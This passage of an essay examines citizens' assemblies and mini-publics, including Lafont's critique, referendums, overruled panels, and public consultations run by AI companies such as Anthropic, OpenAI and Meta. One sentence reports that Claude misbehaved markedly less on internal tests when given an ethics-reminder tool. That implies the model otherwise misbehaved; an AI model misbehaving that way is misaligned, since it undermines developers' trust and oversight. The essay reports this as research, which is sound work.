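6. Discussion makes the likeness weaker. Members learn things and change their minds, which is the purpose of the exercise, while the public stays where it was.
7. A binding decision therefore asks outsiders to defer blindly.

The fifth step is the hardest to answer. Suppose a panel votes 60 to 40 to allow the release of a powerful AI model, and an outsider would have forbidden it. Forty panelists who heard all the evidence agree with the outsider, so the outsider has no reason to think that taking part would have led them to vote for release.

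One reply is that every government asks for deference. Most people have read hardly any of the laws they live under, and many voted for the losing side. Lafont can answer that they can still vote the government out and pick a party whose values they share. Members of a mini-public could face other kinds of accountability. They could publish their reasons and answer questions in public, and a court or parliament could be allowed to overturn their decisions. Such accountability weakens the second step, but outsiders would still have no say in who the members are.

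Deferring to a panel also doesn't seem blind when anyone can read its evidence and reasons. Lafont responds that people who check the reasons are trusting themselves rather than the panel, and that those who check and disagree must obey anyway. That is a good response if the panel's decision is binding, but a much weaker one if the panel only gives advice, which people are free to reject. Someone with no settled opinion can sensibly give weight to a panel that voted 90 to 10 after four weekends of evidence, and rather less to one that split 52 to 48.

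Lafont accepts mini-publics that advise, although officials can ignore their advice. A minority can use a mini-public to show that a representative group came to agree with it after hearing the arguments, which is better evidence than the minority's insistence that it is right. Lafont wants the advice addressed to the public as well as to officials, because a public that never hears the arguments remains easy to manipulate. The philosopher Philip Pettit proposed putting criminal sentencing under a commission that included ordinary people, so that politicians could not exploit anger after a horrific crime. Lafont objects that the anger would remain for the next politician to exploit.

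### British Columbia's referendum

A referendum avoids both problems, since officials can't shelve the proposal and outsiders get a vote on it. The best-known example began in 2004, when the government of British Columbia, Canada, asked 160 randomly selected citizens to consider how the province elects its legislature. The subject suited an assembly because legislators have an interest in keeping the rules they were elected under.

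Members met roughly every other weekend, according to ParticipateDB's *British Columbia Citizens Assembly on Electoral Reform*. They held 50 public hearings and received 1,603 written submissions. They recommended a single transferable vote, in which voters rank the candidates and each district elects several members. The government promised to introduce legislation in time for the 2009 election if voters approved the system. The question on the ballot named the assembly's own proposal, so no official could weaken it before the vote. In its final report, the Citizens' Assembly on Electoral Reform also asked for a review after three elections, with citizens taking part.

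British Columbia's assembly did not control the threshold for approving the new electoral system it proposed. The proposal needed 60% of the vote across the province and a majority in at least 60% of the districts. In the May 2005 referendum, it won a majority in 77 of the 79 districts but only 57.7% of the vote, so it failed. It would have passed under simple majority rule. A convener that offers a referendum should therefore say at the start what result will count as approval, and why.

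The vote also gives some idea of how far members' views can move away from the public's. Members had endorsed the proposal by 146 votes to 7, or 95%. A majority of voters also supported it, but a much smaller one, as Lafont's sixth step would predict.

Lafont also objects to referendums because voters who don't know why the mini-public reached its conclusion will vote on the same uninformed opinions as before, wasting the months of study. Organisers can reduce this problem. Már and Gastil's Oregon experiment suggests that reading a panel's statement can change people's minds, so every voter should receive a short one with the ballot, including the minority's reasons.

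### What outsiders say about binding power

Lafont's argument is about what outsiders have reason to accept, and researchers have used conjoint experiments to test what they do accept. For *Empowered Minipublics for Democratic Renewal*, Goldberg, Lindell and Bächtiger (2024) ran the same experiment in the United States, Ireland and Finland, with 6,057 people in total. Respondents watched a video about mini-publics, read arguments about their design, and then chose five times between two imaginary ones. The descriptions varied at random in nine ways, including size, membership and whether the result was advice to officials, a recommendation followed by a referendum, or a binding decision.

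People were 4.1 percentage points less likely to choose a mini-public that made binding decisions than one that advised officials. Adding a referendum to the recommendation made no detectable difference. People were 5.7 points more likely to choose a group that mixed citizens and politicians than one of citizens alone. They also preferred random selection, larger groups and clear majorities.

Goldberg and colleagues describe citizens as "very reluctant" to give mini-publics such power, which seems too strong. If people chose the advisory and referendum versions equally often, a difference of 4.1 points means they picked each of those about 51% of the time and the binding version about 47%, which is only a mild preference. This preference was similar in all three countries, even though Ireland has held several well-known citizens' assemblies, so familiarity with them may do little to change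 it.

An earlier German experiment with 2,039 people found an even smaller effect. *Catching the 'Deliberative Wave'* (Goldberg and Bächtiger, 2022) reports that making the decision binding lowered ratings by about 2.5 points, while a result that matched the respondent's own opinion raised them by about 6.5 points. People therefore cared more about what the forum decided than about whether the decision was binding. The two studies share two authors and much of their design, so a test by other researchers would be stronger confirmation.

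Disaffected Germans were more open to binding decisions than others. This group included people who were dissatisfied with democracy, thought politicians did not respond to them, or held populist attitudes. But most of them were indifferent to binding power rather than in favour of it.

In the three-country study, people who distrusted politicians had a weaker preference for including them in the group, but were not more supportive of binding decisions. People who trusted other citizens to make political decisions were more open to binding decisions, as were people who had taken part in a mini-public. These past participants made up only about 4% of the sample, however, and may have liked the idea before they joined. Even the more open groups did not clearly favour binding power.

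### Influence without the final say

The ladder polls and the experiments seem to conflict. People in the polls overwhelmingly wanted partnership, which ranks above advice on the ladder, but people in the experiments preferred mini-publics that only advise.

Most of the conflict disappears because the questions are about different people's power. The ladder question concerns how officials treat residents, so someone who picks partnership is asking for a bigger share for people like themselves. The experiments were about a group of strangers making decisions for everyone else. A person can want officials to listen more without wanting 150 strangers to make the final decision. Respondents in both cases also seemed to want neither side in charge alone, since hardly anyone in the polls chose citizen control and respondents in the experiments liked groups that included politicians.

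The Geraldton panels suggest that people can feel like partners without having the final say. Members answered the ladder questions on the first day, at the midpoint and on the last day, and the gap between what they wanted and what they saw shrank by about two thirds. They gave their last answers before they knew what the council would decide, so they were probably reacting to the powers they had used and the staff they had worked with. However, there were only 63 members, nobody surveyed a comparison group, and the university team that studied the panels had also helped to design them.

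Part of the conflict remains, because a panel that can only recommend still ranks below partnership on Arnstein's ladder, however well officials treat it. Partnership requires rules that neither side can change alone. The experiments did not offer respondents rules of that kind, such as a law requiring the legislature to adopt, amend or reject a panel's proposals in a recorded vote within three months. Under such a law, politicians whom people outside the panel can remove would still make the decision, which answers Lafont's objection, but they could not ignore the proposals.

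This would be a sensible arrangement for most panels on AI. Researchers could add it to the next conjoint experiment as a fourth option. If people preferred it to plain advice, that would be better evidence that they want a real share in decisions than the ladder polls provide. If they didn't, many of those who chose "partnership" in those polls may only have wanted officials to treat them with respect.

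## Answering the recommendations

A panel that can only recommend depends on officials to act on its advice. *Can the use of minipublics backfire?* (Van Dijk and Lefevere, 2022) cites an OECD count of 55 mini-publics. Authorities carried out all of the recommendations in about 40% of cases, some in about 50%, and none in about 10%. Scholars have long warned that people who see such advice ignored may end up more dissatisfied than if nobody had asked for it. If that is right, a government that doubts it will act on a panel's advice would do better not to hold one.

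### Is overruling people worse than not asking?

Van Dijk and Lefevere tested the warning in the summer of 2020 on 3,102 people in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking region of Belgium. Respondents ranked eight transport measures, such as cycle lanes and railways, by preference. They then read one of five versions of an invented newspaper article about how the Flemish government had chosen to spend an extra €10 million on transport. In three versions, the government had set up a panel of 50 randomly selected residents, who recommended two of the eight measures. The government then adopted both, one or neither, and replaced any it rejected with others from the list. In the other two versions, there was no panel, and the government decided either after internal discussion or after consulting experts and interest groups.

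*Scaling Up?* (Germann, Marien and Muradova, 2022) ran a similar test on 1,309 Irish citizens. As in the Irish experiment on a mini-public's membership, the imaginary decision was about a universal basic income and always went against what the respondent wanted. The researchers varied whether a citizens' assembly had given advice, which side it had taken, and whether parliament or a referendum had made the decision. Because the respondent always lost, the decision followed the assembly's advice when the assembly had opposed the respondent's view and went against it when the assembly had shared that view.

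The table shows how ratings differed from those of people who read about a decision made without a panel. For Flanders, those people read about a government that held only internal discussions.

| Rating | Advice followed | Advice overruled |
|---|---|---|
| Flanders, scale of 1 to 7: fairness of the process | +0.64 | −0.64 |
| Flanders: acceptance of the decision | +0.45 | −0.53 |
| Flanders: trust in the government on transport | +0.20 | −0.26 |
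| Flanders: trust in the government generally | No detectable change | −0.24 |
| Ireland, scale of 0 to 10: fairness of the process | +0.96 | +0.45 |
| Ireland: acceptance of the decision | +0.58 | No detectable change |

In both countries, people preferred a government that followed the advice. Irish respondents even thought a process fairer when the government followed an assembly they disagreed with than when it overruled one they agreed with. Only the Flemish study found a backlash, with overruling a panel lowering the fairness rating by about 11% of the scale. In Ireland, an overruled assembly was still slightly better than none.

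The Flemish government also lost support when it adopted only one of the two measures, with ratings 0.15 to 0.32 points lower than for a decision made without a panel. Since partial adoption is common, this may be the most worrying result for conveners. Van Dijk and Lefevere had made no prediction about it and advise caution. The story was also a harsh test, because the government dropped half of a very short list and gave no reason. A government that adopts twelve of twenty recommendations and explains why it rejected the other eight might do better.

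The Irish respondents had all lost, but that doesn't explain why they were more forgiving. In Flanders, overruling the panel seemed to reduce acceptance most among people who disliked the outcome, so a sample made up entirely of people who had lost should have shown a larger backlash.

A more likely explanation is that the comparison groups knew different things. All the Irish respondents learned that an assembly might advise on the decision before they read about it, so those who then read that there had been no assembly had some reason to feel they had been denied one, whereas the Flemish articles about a decision without a panel never mentioned citizens. The Flemish government had also set up the panel itself and then spent the money on something else, which looks more like a broken promise than a parliament voting down a proposal does. Ireland had also held several national assemblies,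 and politicians had not acted on some of their recommendations, so readers there may have thought it normal to overrule one. Nobody has yet tested both stories in both countries to separate these explanations.

In the Irish study, making the final decision by referendum rather than by a vote in parliament raised the fairness rating by about 1.5 points, more than an assembly did even when its advice prevailed. Whether politicians or voters had overruled the assembly made no detectable difference. Nearly all of the assembly's effect came from people with little trust in politicians. Those who trusted politicians gave much the same ratings with or without an assembly.

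A British experiment found no backlash either. Seyd, Cichocka and Panayiotou (2022), in *Decision responsiveness and the legitimacy of public agencies*, asked 401 people to judge an imaginary council's decision about a mobile phone mast that most residents opposed. When the council went against the majority, people judged its decision no less legitimate if it had held meetings first. However, in the version without meetings, a local radio phone-in had shown what residents thought. The council therefore ignored a known majority in both versions, so the experiment is a weak test of whether it is better not to ask.

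Seyd and colleagues suggest that a backlash may occur only when people personally lose something. An older laboratory experiment by Hibbing and Theiss-Morse, which Van Dijk and Lefevere describe, is consistent with this. A decision-maker kept $17 of $20 and gave the participant $3. Participants who had been allowed to speak beforehand thought him less fair than those who had not. He had asked for their views and then profited from ignoring them. A ministry that promotes AI investment while consulting on AI rules should expect some people to see it the same way.

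### What invented stories leave out

Respondents in these experiments spent a few minutes reading about strangers. They had not given up weekends, waited a year for an answer or watched a minister make a promise on television. Only about 40% of the Irish respondents could later recall exactly what the imaginary decision was and how it had been made, although the results were similar among those who could. The Flemish sample came from a volunteer survey panel with too many men, older people and graduates. None of the studies can show what happens when a government overrules one panel after another or never replies.

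Evidence from real decisions is less clear but points to the same risk. A chapter in *The Impacts of Democratic Innovations* analyses 143 cases of environmental decision-making. People with a stake in a decision were slightly less likely to accept it when citizens and civic groups were more widely involved. This was clearest when participants had little influence. The link may not be causal, since officials may involve more people when a decision is already contentious. Wide involvement can also alert people to a plan they would otherwise have missed.

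Van Dijk, Werner and Marien (2024) surveyed 1,579 Belgians for *The perceived problem-solving potential of deliberative minipublics* and found that they expected mini-publics to improve only moderately on ordinary politics. High hopes are therefore probably not the main problem. Those most dissatisfied with democracy expected the most. A convener can attract interest without promising to adopt every recommendation, but is most likely to disappoint the dissatisfied, whose trust is hardest to win back.

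### Getting the outcome one wanted

In the British study, whether the council had consulted residents and whether it had followed their wishes mattered only to people who disliked its decision. In the German experiment described earlier, people also cared more about the outcome than about whether it was binding.

Outcome favourability doesn't explain everything, though. Flemish respondents thought it unfair for the government to overrule the panel, even when they preferred the government's measures. But those who liked these measures most were not detectably less willing to accept the decision, so people could think it unfair and still accept it.

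An official reply therefore has to be acceptable to the people who lost, and reasons may persuade fewer of them than officials hope. In some versions of the British story, the council had asked independent scientists what would be in residents' best interests and followed their advice. This raised the decision's average legitimacy rating by 0.7 points on a ten-point scale, but had no effect among people who disliked the outcome.

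That is only one kind of reason, and not a very good one, because "Experts say this is best for you" doesn't address anyone's objection to a mast. A separate check found that mentioning scientists only modestly strengthened people's belief that the council had considered residents' interests. An answer to the objection itself, such as a measurement of the radiation at the nearest school, might have persuaded more people. The Flemish article gave no reasons, so it cannot show whether a good explanation would have prevented the backlash.

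### France's climate convention

In 2018, a fuel tax intended to reduce emissions set off the yellow vest protests in France. The following April, President Emmanuel Macron announced a citizens' convention on climate policy and said there would be "no filter" on its proposals, according to the Carnegie Endowment. They were to go to parliament or a referendum as the members had written them. The convention's 150 randomly selected members had to find ways to cut the country's carbon emissions by 40% before 2030 (Courant, 2021, *The promises and disappointments of the French Citizens’ Convention for Climate*). They met seven times between October 2019 and June 2020, and lawyers helped them draft proposals the state could adopt.

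The members approved 149 measures, and Macron committed to 146, according to *Deliberating on Climate Action*, an account by researchers who observed the debates. He rejected a tax on dividends, a lower speed limit on motorways and a change to the preamble of the constitution. Accounts differ more about what happened next.

| Source | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Macron, June 2020 | Measures he said he would follow | 146 of 149, or 98% |
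| Courant, June 2021 | What the government did with the recommendations | 53% rejected, 37% weakened or otherwise changed |
| Averchenkova and colleagues, 2025 | What had become of the recommendations | 20% implemented, 51% implemented in a modified form |
| Pfeffer, 2026 | Recommendations that made a difference to policy | About one in three |

The second row is a count that Germann and colleagues quote from Courant. The third comes from *Policy Impact of the French Citizens' Convention for the Climate* (Averchenkova, Koehl and Smith, 2025), which concluded that the convention had more effect than people generally assume. Some of the improvement since 2021 is probably because laws take years to draft and apply. The rest may depend on what each study counted as a modified version of a proposal. For example, the convention wanted to end domestic flights wherever a train could make the journey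 in under four hours, but the law set the limit at two and a half. A minister could call that adoption even if members of the convention saw it as a defeat.

The members met again in February 2021 to grade the government's response. On average, they gave the government 3.3 out of 10 for taking their proposals into account and 2.5 for how close its decisions would bring France to the emissions target. Parliament had not yet passed the main climate law, but the members had already seen the government's draft.

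*Do Minipublics Enhance Effective Democratic Decision-Making?* (Pfeffer et al., 2026) examined 488 recommendations from six climate assemblies in Western Europe. It used more than 400 documents and 76 interviews and surveys with experts to assess what governments would have done if the assemblies had never met. Three assemblies had no impact on policy and two had very little. The French convention had by far the most impact and the loudest public discontent.

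Pfeffer attributes both to the president's promise. The promise brought the convention legal help and unusual media attention, and campaigners and opposition politicians could compare every draft law with the original proposals. This put pressure on the government but also convinced much of the public that the exercise had failed. Courant called it a promise the state could not keep. A more cautious promise would have caused less disappointment but might also have achieved less.

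Only one of the six assemblies had such a strong mandate, so the effect of the promise is hard to separate from other unusual circumstances in France at the time. The judgments about what would have happened anyway also depend partly on the accounts of officials, who may be reluctant to admit that 150 citizens changed their minds. Even so, much of the pressure seems to have arisen because people could compare each proposal with the government's response. A convener can make that comparison possible without promising to adopt anything. Giraudet (2022), reporting on the same convention, called for a stronger commitment on how a government must follow up an assembly's proposals.

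### Ireland's assemblies and referendums

Ireland is the usual example of a government that acted on the public's recommendations. In 2017, its Citizens' Assembly considered the country's near-total constitutional ban on abortion, and 64% of members voted to allow abortion without the woman having to give a reason, most of them favoring a limit on how late in pregnancy. A committee of both houses of parliament examined the recommendations, the government called a referendum, and in May 2018 about 66% of voters chose to lift the ban.

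This case was easier than it looks because, as Pfeffer notes, politicians widely accepted that the law had to change but feared a backlash from their own voters. The assembly let them share the responsibility. Other recommendations were less convenient, such as an Irish mini-public's proposal for a fixed-term parliament, which Germann and colleagues say led to no change.

Another assembly, on gender equality, finished in 2021. It wanted to replace a passage in the constitution that praises a woman's "life within the home" and says that mothers should not have to neglect their duties there by going out to work. The new wording would apply to both sexes and oblige the state to take reasonable measures to support care at home and in the wider community. The government's version said only that the state would "strive" to support the care that family members give one another, which was a weaker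 duty and left out care in the wider community.

In March 2024, about 74% of voters rejected the government's wording. On the same day, about 68% rejected a second amendment, which would have extended the constitution's definition of the family to "durable relationships" outside marriage. The assembly had also wanted to protect families not based on marriage, but the government chose the phrase "durable relationships".

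Voters had various reasons for rejecting the amendments, so the result doesn't show that the government's departure from the assembly's advice caused the defeat, or that the assembly's own wording would have passed. Some carers and disability campaigners opposed the care amendment because it was too weak, but other voters opposed any change, disliked the government, or couldn't tell what a durable relationship was. Many voters may not have known that the assembly's wording existed. In British Columbia, by contrast, voters were judging the assembly's own proposal.

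The Irish government may have had good reasons for its wording. For instance, a firm duty to support care could have led to court cases about public spending. The government could still have printed the assembly's text and its own side by side in the information sent to voters, with the reason for each change. It could also have shown its draft to the assembly's former members and published their opinion before finalizing the ballot question.

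### What a good reply contains

Officials often give no reason for changing or rejecting a proposal. In another chapter of *The Impacts of Democratic Innovations*, Fernández-Martínez, Font and Smith report on about 600 proposals from 39 participatory processes in Spanish towns and cities. Local authorities had fully carried out 35% of the proposals, partly carried out or changed 31%, and rejected or ignored another 31%. The researchers looked for public explanations for 276 of the changed or dropped proposals and found none for about two-thirds of them. Most of the proposals were modest, so explaining a refusal would not have taken long. The study recorded only whether an explanation existed, so the share of proposals that received a convincing one may be even smaller.

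A convener should set the date of its reply before the panel first meets, and name the person who will sign it. Once the recommendations are out, a minister who dislikes them has an incentive to wait until press coverage fades or an election intervenes. If only parliament can make the change, the government can still promise to say by a certain date whether it will introduce a bill.

Each recommendation needs its own answer, next to the panel's exact words. A general reply lets officials write at length about the proposals they like. Readers of the European Commission's summary might miss the difference between the virtual worlds panel's demand for a compulsory opt-in and the Commission's voluntary code, but it is obvious when the two appear side by side.

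Officials also need to be able to reply that they are already doing what the panel asked. In Pfeffer's study, about four in ten of the recommendations that had no impact added little to what governments were already doing or planning. But this reply is easy to abuse, so officials who give it should name the existing policy, say when it began and list anything the panel asked for that it doesn't cover.

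Officials who reject a recommendation should give the real reason. The proposal may be illegal or too expensive, the evidence may be against it, or officials may weigh the risks differently. They tend to avoid giving this last reason because it sounds arrogant, and cite cost or technical difficulty instead. That is a mistake, because a critic who disproves the stated reason will expect the decision to change. People whose recommendation is rejected may not find the real reason persuasive either, but they can argue with it.

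The hospital that wanted to use an AI model in its emergency department can serve as an example. Suppose that it convened a panel of patients, who recommended against the model. One entry in its reply might look like this, with all details invented:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Recommendation 7, in the panel's words | "Do not use a computer to decide who is seen first." (31 votes to 9) |
| Answer | Accepted in part |
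| What the hospital will do | From 1 June, a nurse will decide the order. The model may suggest moving a patient up, but never down |
| What the hospital refuses | The panel wanted no model in the department. The hospital will keep one |
| Reason | In a six-month trial, the model noticed 14 seriously ill patients whom nurses had placed too low. The hospital considers this more important than the panel's objection |
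| What would change this answer | Evidence that nurses follow the model's suggestions without examining the patient |
| Person responsible | Director of emergency care |
| Check | Next 1 March, by an outside auditor and two members of the panel, who will publish their findings |

Officials would most like to leave out the fourth row. Without it, the hospital could announce that it had accepted the recommendation, since a nurse now makes the decision, and patients would find out about the model later. The row about what would change the answer gives the losing side something to look for and commits the hospital to a test it could fail.

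The later check matters because it is easy to promise action and then forget about it. If Macron's had been the only count of the French measures, the convention would have looked like a triumph, and Courant's count alone would have missed the proposals that the state adopted afterwards. Checking after one year and again after four would show which promises were broken and which proposals were adopted late, as long as both checks used the same definition of "implemented". The convener should write down that definition before anyone knows which proposals will meet it.

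Former panel members should take part in the check, because they know what they meant. They should not be the only judges, since they may mark down any compromise, just as officials may count every compromise as a success. For the French flights, an auditor could report that the government adopted the idea but shortened the limit from four hours to two and a half, and could state how many routes this exempted. Readers could then decide how much of the proposal had survived.

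## When an AI company asks the public

An AI company that consults the public is asking about its own behavior, whereas a ministry that does so is usually asking how others should behave. The company picks the topic, owns the model that the answers are supposed to change, judges whether the change has worked, and can end the exercise whenever it likes. Participants can't vote the company out, and they usually have no enforceable promise like the one that let Greenpeace defeat the British government in court.

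A company has an advantage over a government, which may need years to pass a law after it accepts a panel's advice. The company can put a public preference into the training of its next model, so it can't blame parliament if nothing comes of the advice.

Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, published a survey of 51,993 Americans in which 15% trusted AI companies to decide how to develop and use AI. This was the lowest figure for any institution in the survey; 20% trusted the federal government and 43% trusted independent experts.

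### Anthropic's public constitution

Anthropic trains Claude partly with a method called Constitutional AI. Staff write a list of principles, called the constitution. A model repeatedly compares two responses and picks the one that fits a principle better, and Anthropic uses those choices to train Claude. In 2023 the company and the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a non-profit, asked members of the public to write such a list.

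For the project described in *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024), a survey company recruited 1,002 American adults, balanced by age, gender, income and region. The organisers accepted only people who had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because pilot participants who had not passed this filter sent in gibberish. The filter was understandable, but it probably excluded a large share of the people the technology would affect, since only 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT in March 2023.

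The invitation read "Help us pick rules for our AI chatbot!" Participants voted on one another's statements using Polis, the opinion-grouping tool, and could add their own. They cast 38,252 votes and submitted 1,127 statements, which CIP cut to 275 by removing any that were duplicate, nonsensical, offensive, irrelevant or technically impossible. For example, it removed a demand that the AI report illegal activity, which a chatbot couldn't do in 2023. Many AI models can now send emails and fill in forms, so the same demand would deserve serious consideration today.

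The organisers kept the statements on which the two opinion groups most agreed, and stopped when they had as many separate ideas as Anthropic's own constitution contained. A statement that 85% of each group accepted would have been almost exactly at the cut-off. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a legal paper, calls this method "a kind of rule by the majority", but it required broader agreement than a majority.

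Such a high bar protects a minority from rules it strongly opposes, but it also excludes principles people disagree about. Participants split over whether an AI should put the common good above individual rights, so the constitution contains neither that rule nor its opposite. Instead, it contains 75 principles that few people would dispute, such as choosing the most honest or least scary response. Even these can conflict, since an honest answer to a question about cancer may be frightening. Huang and colleagues left the model to resolve such conflicts, although public judgment would probably have been most useful there.

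Anthropic then trained two small test models that differed only in their constitutions. The models did about equally well on language and mathematics tests, and the one with the public's constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories tested. People who compared the two found them about equally helpful but rated the one with Anthropic's constitution slightly more harmless, a gap equivalent to winning about 53% of comparisons.

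Participants had been told in the instructions that their rules would "directly instruct our AI chatbot's behavior". The full list was used to instruct a test model, and Anthropic has said that one principle from it was used for Claude.

### One preference, from comment to chatbot

That principle concerned disability, and Anthropic documented enough of the process for an outsider to follow it most of the way.

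| Step | What happened | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Comment | Participants submitted three similar statements, including "AI should be accessible for people with disabilities" | The statements, which are public |
| Vote | The statements passed the cut-off | The votes and the code, which are public |
| Merging | The organisers combined the three into one | The wording before and after |
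| Rewording | The organisers turned the statement into an instruction to prefer whichever response shows people with disabilities the most understanding and is the most accessible and adaptable to them | The wording before and after |
| Test model | The model with the public constitution showed less bias about disability | The published scores |
| Product | Anthropic added a disability principle to Claude's constitution in March 2024 | Anthropic's statement that it did so |
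| Behaviour | Anthropic reported less stereotyping as a result | Very little, without two versions of Claude to compare |

The last three rows are the weak part of the chain. The bias test uses questions that don't give enough information to answer, and measures whether the model falls back on a stereotype. This is useful, but it doesn't measure the accessibility that participants had asked for. A model could avoid every stereotype and still give answers that someone with a learning disability can't follow.

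The test models' constitutions also differed by more than one principle, so the lower bias could have come from any of the 75 principles or from several together. Huang and colleagues say only that the emphasis on accessibility may explain it. Anthropic's *The Claude 3 Model Family* (2024) makes a stronger claim, that the new principle resulted in lower bias. To show this, Anthropic would have to train two copies of the model, one with the principle and one without. *C3AI* (2025), a paper on writing constitutions, noted that researchers had not yet studied how closely a model trained on a constitution follows any particular principle.

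Outsiders could do some of this checking if the company allowed it. In 2026 Anthropic gave three research groups a way to analyse roughly 250,000 conversations from April and May without exposing users' identities. The groups chose their own questions, and the company could review their findings only for privacy, accuracy, confidential information and material that might help people misuse Claude. A disability organisation could use the same arrangement to see whether Claude is accessible in practice.

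In January 2026 Anthropic replaced the list that included the disability principle with a long new constitution that explains the reasons for the behaviour the company wants. Anyone can read it and look for the public's preferences. Anthropic said it had sought feedback from outside experts and earlier versions of Claude, but did not mention another public vote.

### Anthropic's later consultations

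Anthropic has since listened to many more people, but in ways that give them less say over particular rules. It interviewed nearly 81,000 Claude users about their hopes and fears, and used Claude to sort the answers and pick out quotations. The survey of 51,993 Americans was broader because it included people who don't use AI, but respondents picked from lists Anthropic had written.

Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* describes a third approach, a series of conversations in 2026 with scholars, clergy and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. Participants in one session discussed how a mentor can act as an external conscience. Researchers then gave Claude a tool it could call mid-task for a reminder of its ethical commitments, and it misbehaved markedly less on several internal tests. They don't yet know how much of the improvement came from the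 reminder and how much from pausing to call the tool. This is a good example of an outside idea leading to an experiment within months. But the participants were experts and religious leaders whom the company had invited, so the exercise can't show what the public wants.

### OpenAI's grants and its Model Spec

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, began in May 2023 by offering outside teams ten grants of $100,000 each to test ways of letting the public help decide how AI models should behave. It suggested questions such as how a chatbot should discuss public figures. Nearly a thousand teams applied. Each of the ten winners recruited its own participants and tried its own method. OpenAI made clear that the results would not bind it, so it kept control of decisions about ChatGPT. In January 2024 it published what the teams had learned and announced an internal team to build on their work.

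The next step dealt with OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (August 2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries reviewed prompts that OpenAI had selected and on which reasonable people might disagree. Each person reviewed 5 to 20 prompts, ranking four possible responses to each and explaining their choices. A third of the participants lived in the United States, and all could read English.

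Asking about particular responses reveals disagreements that the Anthropic exercise could miss. People who all agree that a chatbot should be "respectful" may disagree about whether a given joke is respectful. The drawback is that participants saw only one case at a time. OpenAI acknowledged that participants judged erotica, for example, without weighing children's safety.

OpenAI then had a reasoning model rank the same responses according to the Model Spec. The participants agreed with this ranking about 80% of the time. OpenAI probably counted pairs of responses, in which case guessing would have scored about 50%, so the agreement is substantial but not overwhelming. The figure measures agreement with one model's reading of the Spec. That reading may already lean toward what people like because, as OpenAI pointed out, it had trained the model on data about human preferences. The figure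 also doesn't show how often ChatGPT itself follows the Spec.

The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Researchers and a reasoning model turned them into proposed changes, which OpenAI reviewed internally. It adopted some for the next version of the Spec, postponed others and rejected the rest "based on principle or feasibility". It also said that changes were less likely for rules with higher priority in the Spec, so the public had the least chance of changing the rules that users can't override.

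Internal review had some value because reviewers considered risks that a participant looking at one conversation could not see, such as political manipulation on a mass scale. But OpenAI never asked participants whether the final proposals reflected what they had meant. Asking would have taken little effort and would have caught a misreading before the company announced that the public's views had changed its rules. OpenAI did publish the participants' rankings and comments, so outsiders can repeat the comparison with a different model as the judge.

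In a later account of the Model Spec, OpenAI described collective alignment as a way "to help keep humanity in control" of AI's behaviour. But a thousand people rank responses that OpenAI has chosen, and OpenAI may reject their advice, so they don't have control in any ordinary sense.

### Meta's Community Forums

Meta came closest to the kind of deliberation that governments use. On 28 and 29 October 2023 it held a Community Forum on chatbots with 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Navigating the Future of AI*. Participants discussed which principles should guide how chatbots give advice and interact with people. The lab used its deliberative polling method, in which people in a random, representative sample answer a questionnaire, discuss the subject with one another and with experts, and then answer again.

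A journalist from Democracy Technologies, a news site about digital participation, watched some of the groups. Participants had received a 50-page briefing. They met online in groups of 8 to 12, with software instead of a human facilitator, and could speak for up to 45 seconds at a time. Some discussions were thoughtful. In one, a participant who found the idea of a romantic relationship with a chatbot creepy then wondered whether it might be less harmful than prostitution. In others, people sat in silence because they didn't know how to end their turn early.

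Broxmeyer (2024) reported the main results for Meta in *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI*. Majorities accepted chatbots that draw on past conversations and chatbots that seem human, in both cases as long as users are informed. Support for using past conversations grew during the discussions, as did the belief that AI has had a positive effect. These may well be people's considered opinions, but they were also convenient for Meta, because a company can inform users with a notice on the screen.

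Broxmeyer wrote that Meta's teams were reviewing the findings to help plan future work, but did not name any product changes. No one had agreed in advance what Meta would do with the results, and the journalist found that some participants were confused about why the company was consulting them. Kris Rose, a governance manager at Meta, said it was fair to ask whether the company was committed to using the results, and that its commitment was "very real".

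Meta had already shown that it could bind itself when it set up the Oversight Board in 2020 to rule on whether Facebook was right to remove particular posts. Meta pays for the board through a trust whose money it can't take back, and has pledged to obey the board's rulings on individual cases unless doing so would break the law. It made no similar commitment to the forum's participants, though it could have promised to reply to each finding by a set date without giving up any control over its products.

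Meta held another forum in October 2024, on AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf. According to Meta, 887 people from India, Turkey, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and South Africa took part. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum* gives one of the forum's two questions as how agents should "provide proactive, personalized experiences for users". Someone who doesn't want an agent to act before being asked, or to build up a profile of its user, has to object to the question before answering it. The European Commission's question about virtual worlds has the same fault.

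### What the companies did not ask

All these exercises were about how a chatbot or agent should behave once it exists. None let participants decide whether to build a more capable model, how quickly to do so, what evidence of safety to require before release, or what to do if a rival released one first. Huang and colleagues acknowledged that they had not addressed the company's governance, and that their work could do harm by distracting people from it.

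Anthropic's survey at least covered the pace of AI development. Asked what would best ensure that AI serves humanity, 27% of respondents put slowing its development among their top three choices, while 47% chose making companies legally liable for harm and 44% chose putting safety before growth. But respondents have no way to hold the company to the results. Anthropic described its existing policy proposals, which include compulsory independent testing, as "relevant to these findings", but did not claim that the findings had led to them.

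The same month, Arab News' *Anthropic says AI labs need coordinated plan to halt development* (2026) reported that Anthropic wanted developers to agree on a verifiable way to slow down or pause if AI began improving itself too fast for society to manage. Anthropic planned to discuss this with policymakers, researchers, civil society groups and other AI companies, but not with a representative group of ordinary people, who would bear the risks if development went too fast and miss out on benefits if it went too slowly.

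Companies have a reason not to ask their own panels how fast the industry should move. A company that slows down alone may lose its lead to one that consults nobody, so its panel can't set the industry's pace. But the company could still ask about decisions it controls, such as how long outside testers should have with a model before release.

### Publicity or influence?

Critics suspect that companies consult the public for publicity and keep the important decisions for themselves. Canning Malkin, a researcher on global citizens' assemblies, told Democracy Technologies that whoever sets the agenda limits the deliberation before anyone has selected the participants. The firms and universities that run these events also have a stake in the events' reputation. The Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy that earns money by running such forums and designed the 2023 forum for Meta, wrote that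 they produce "concrete and actionable recommendations".

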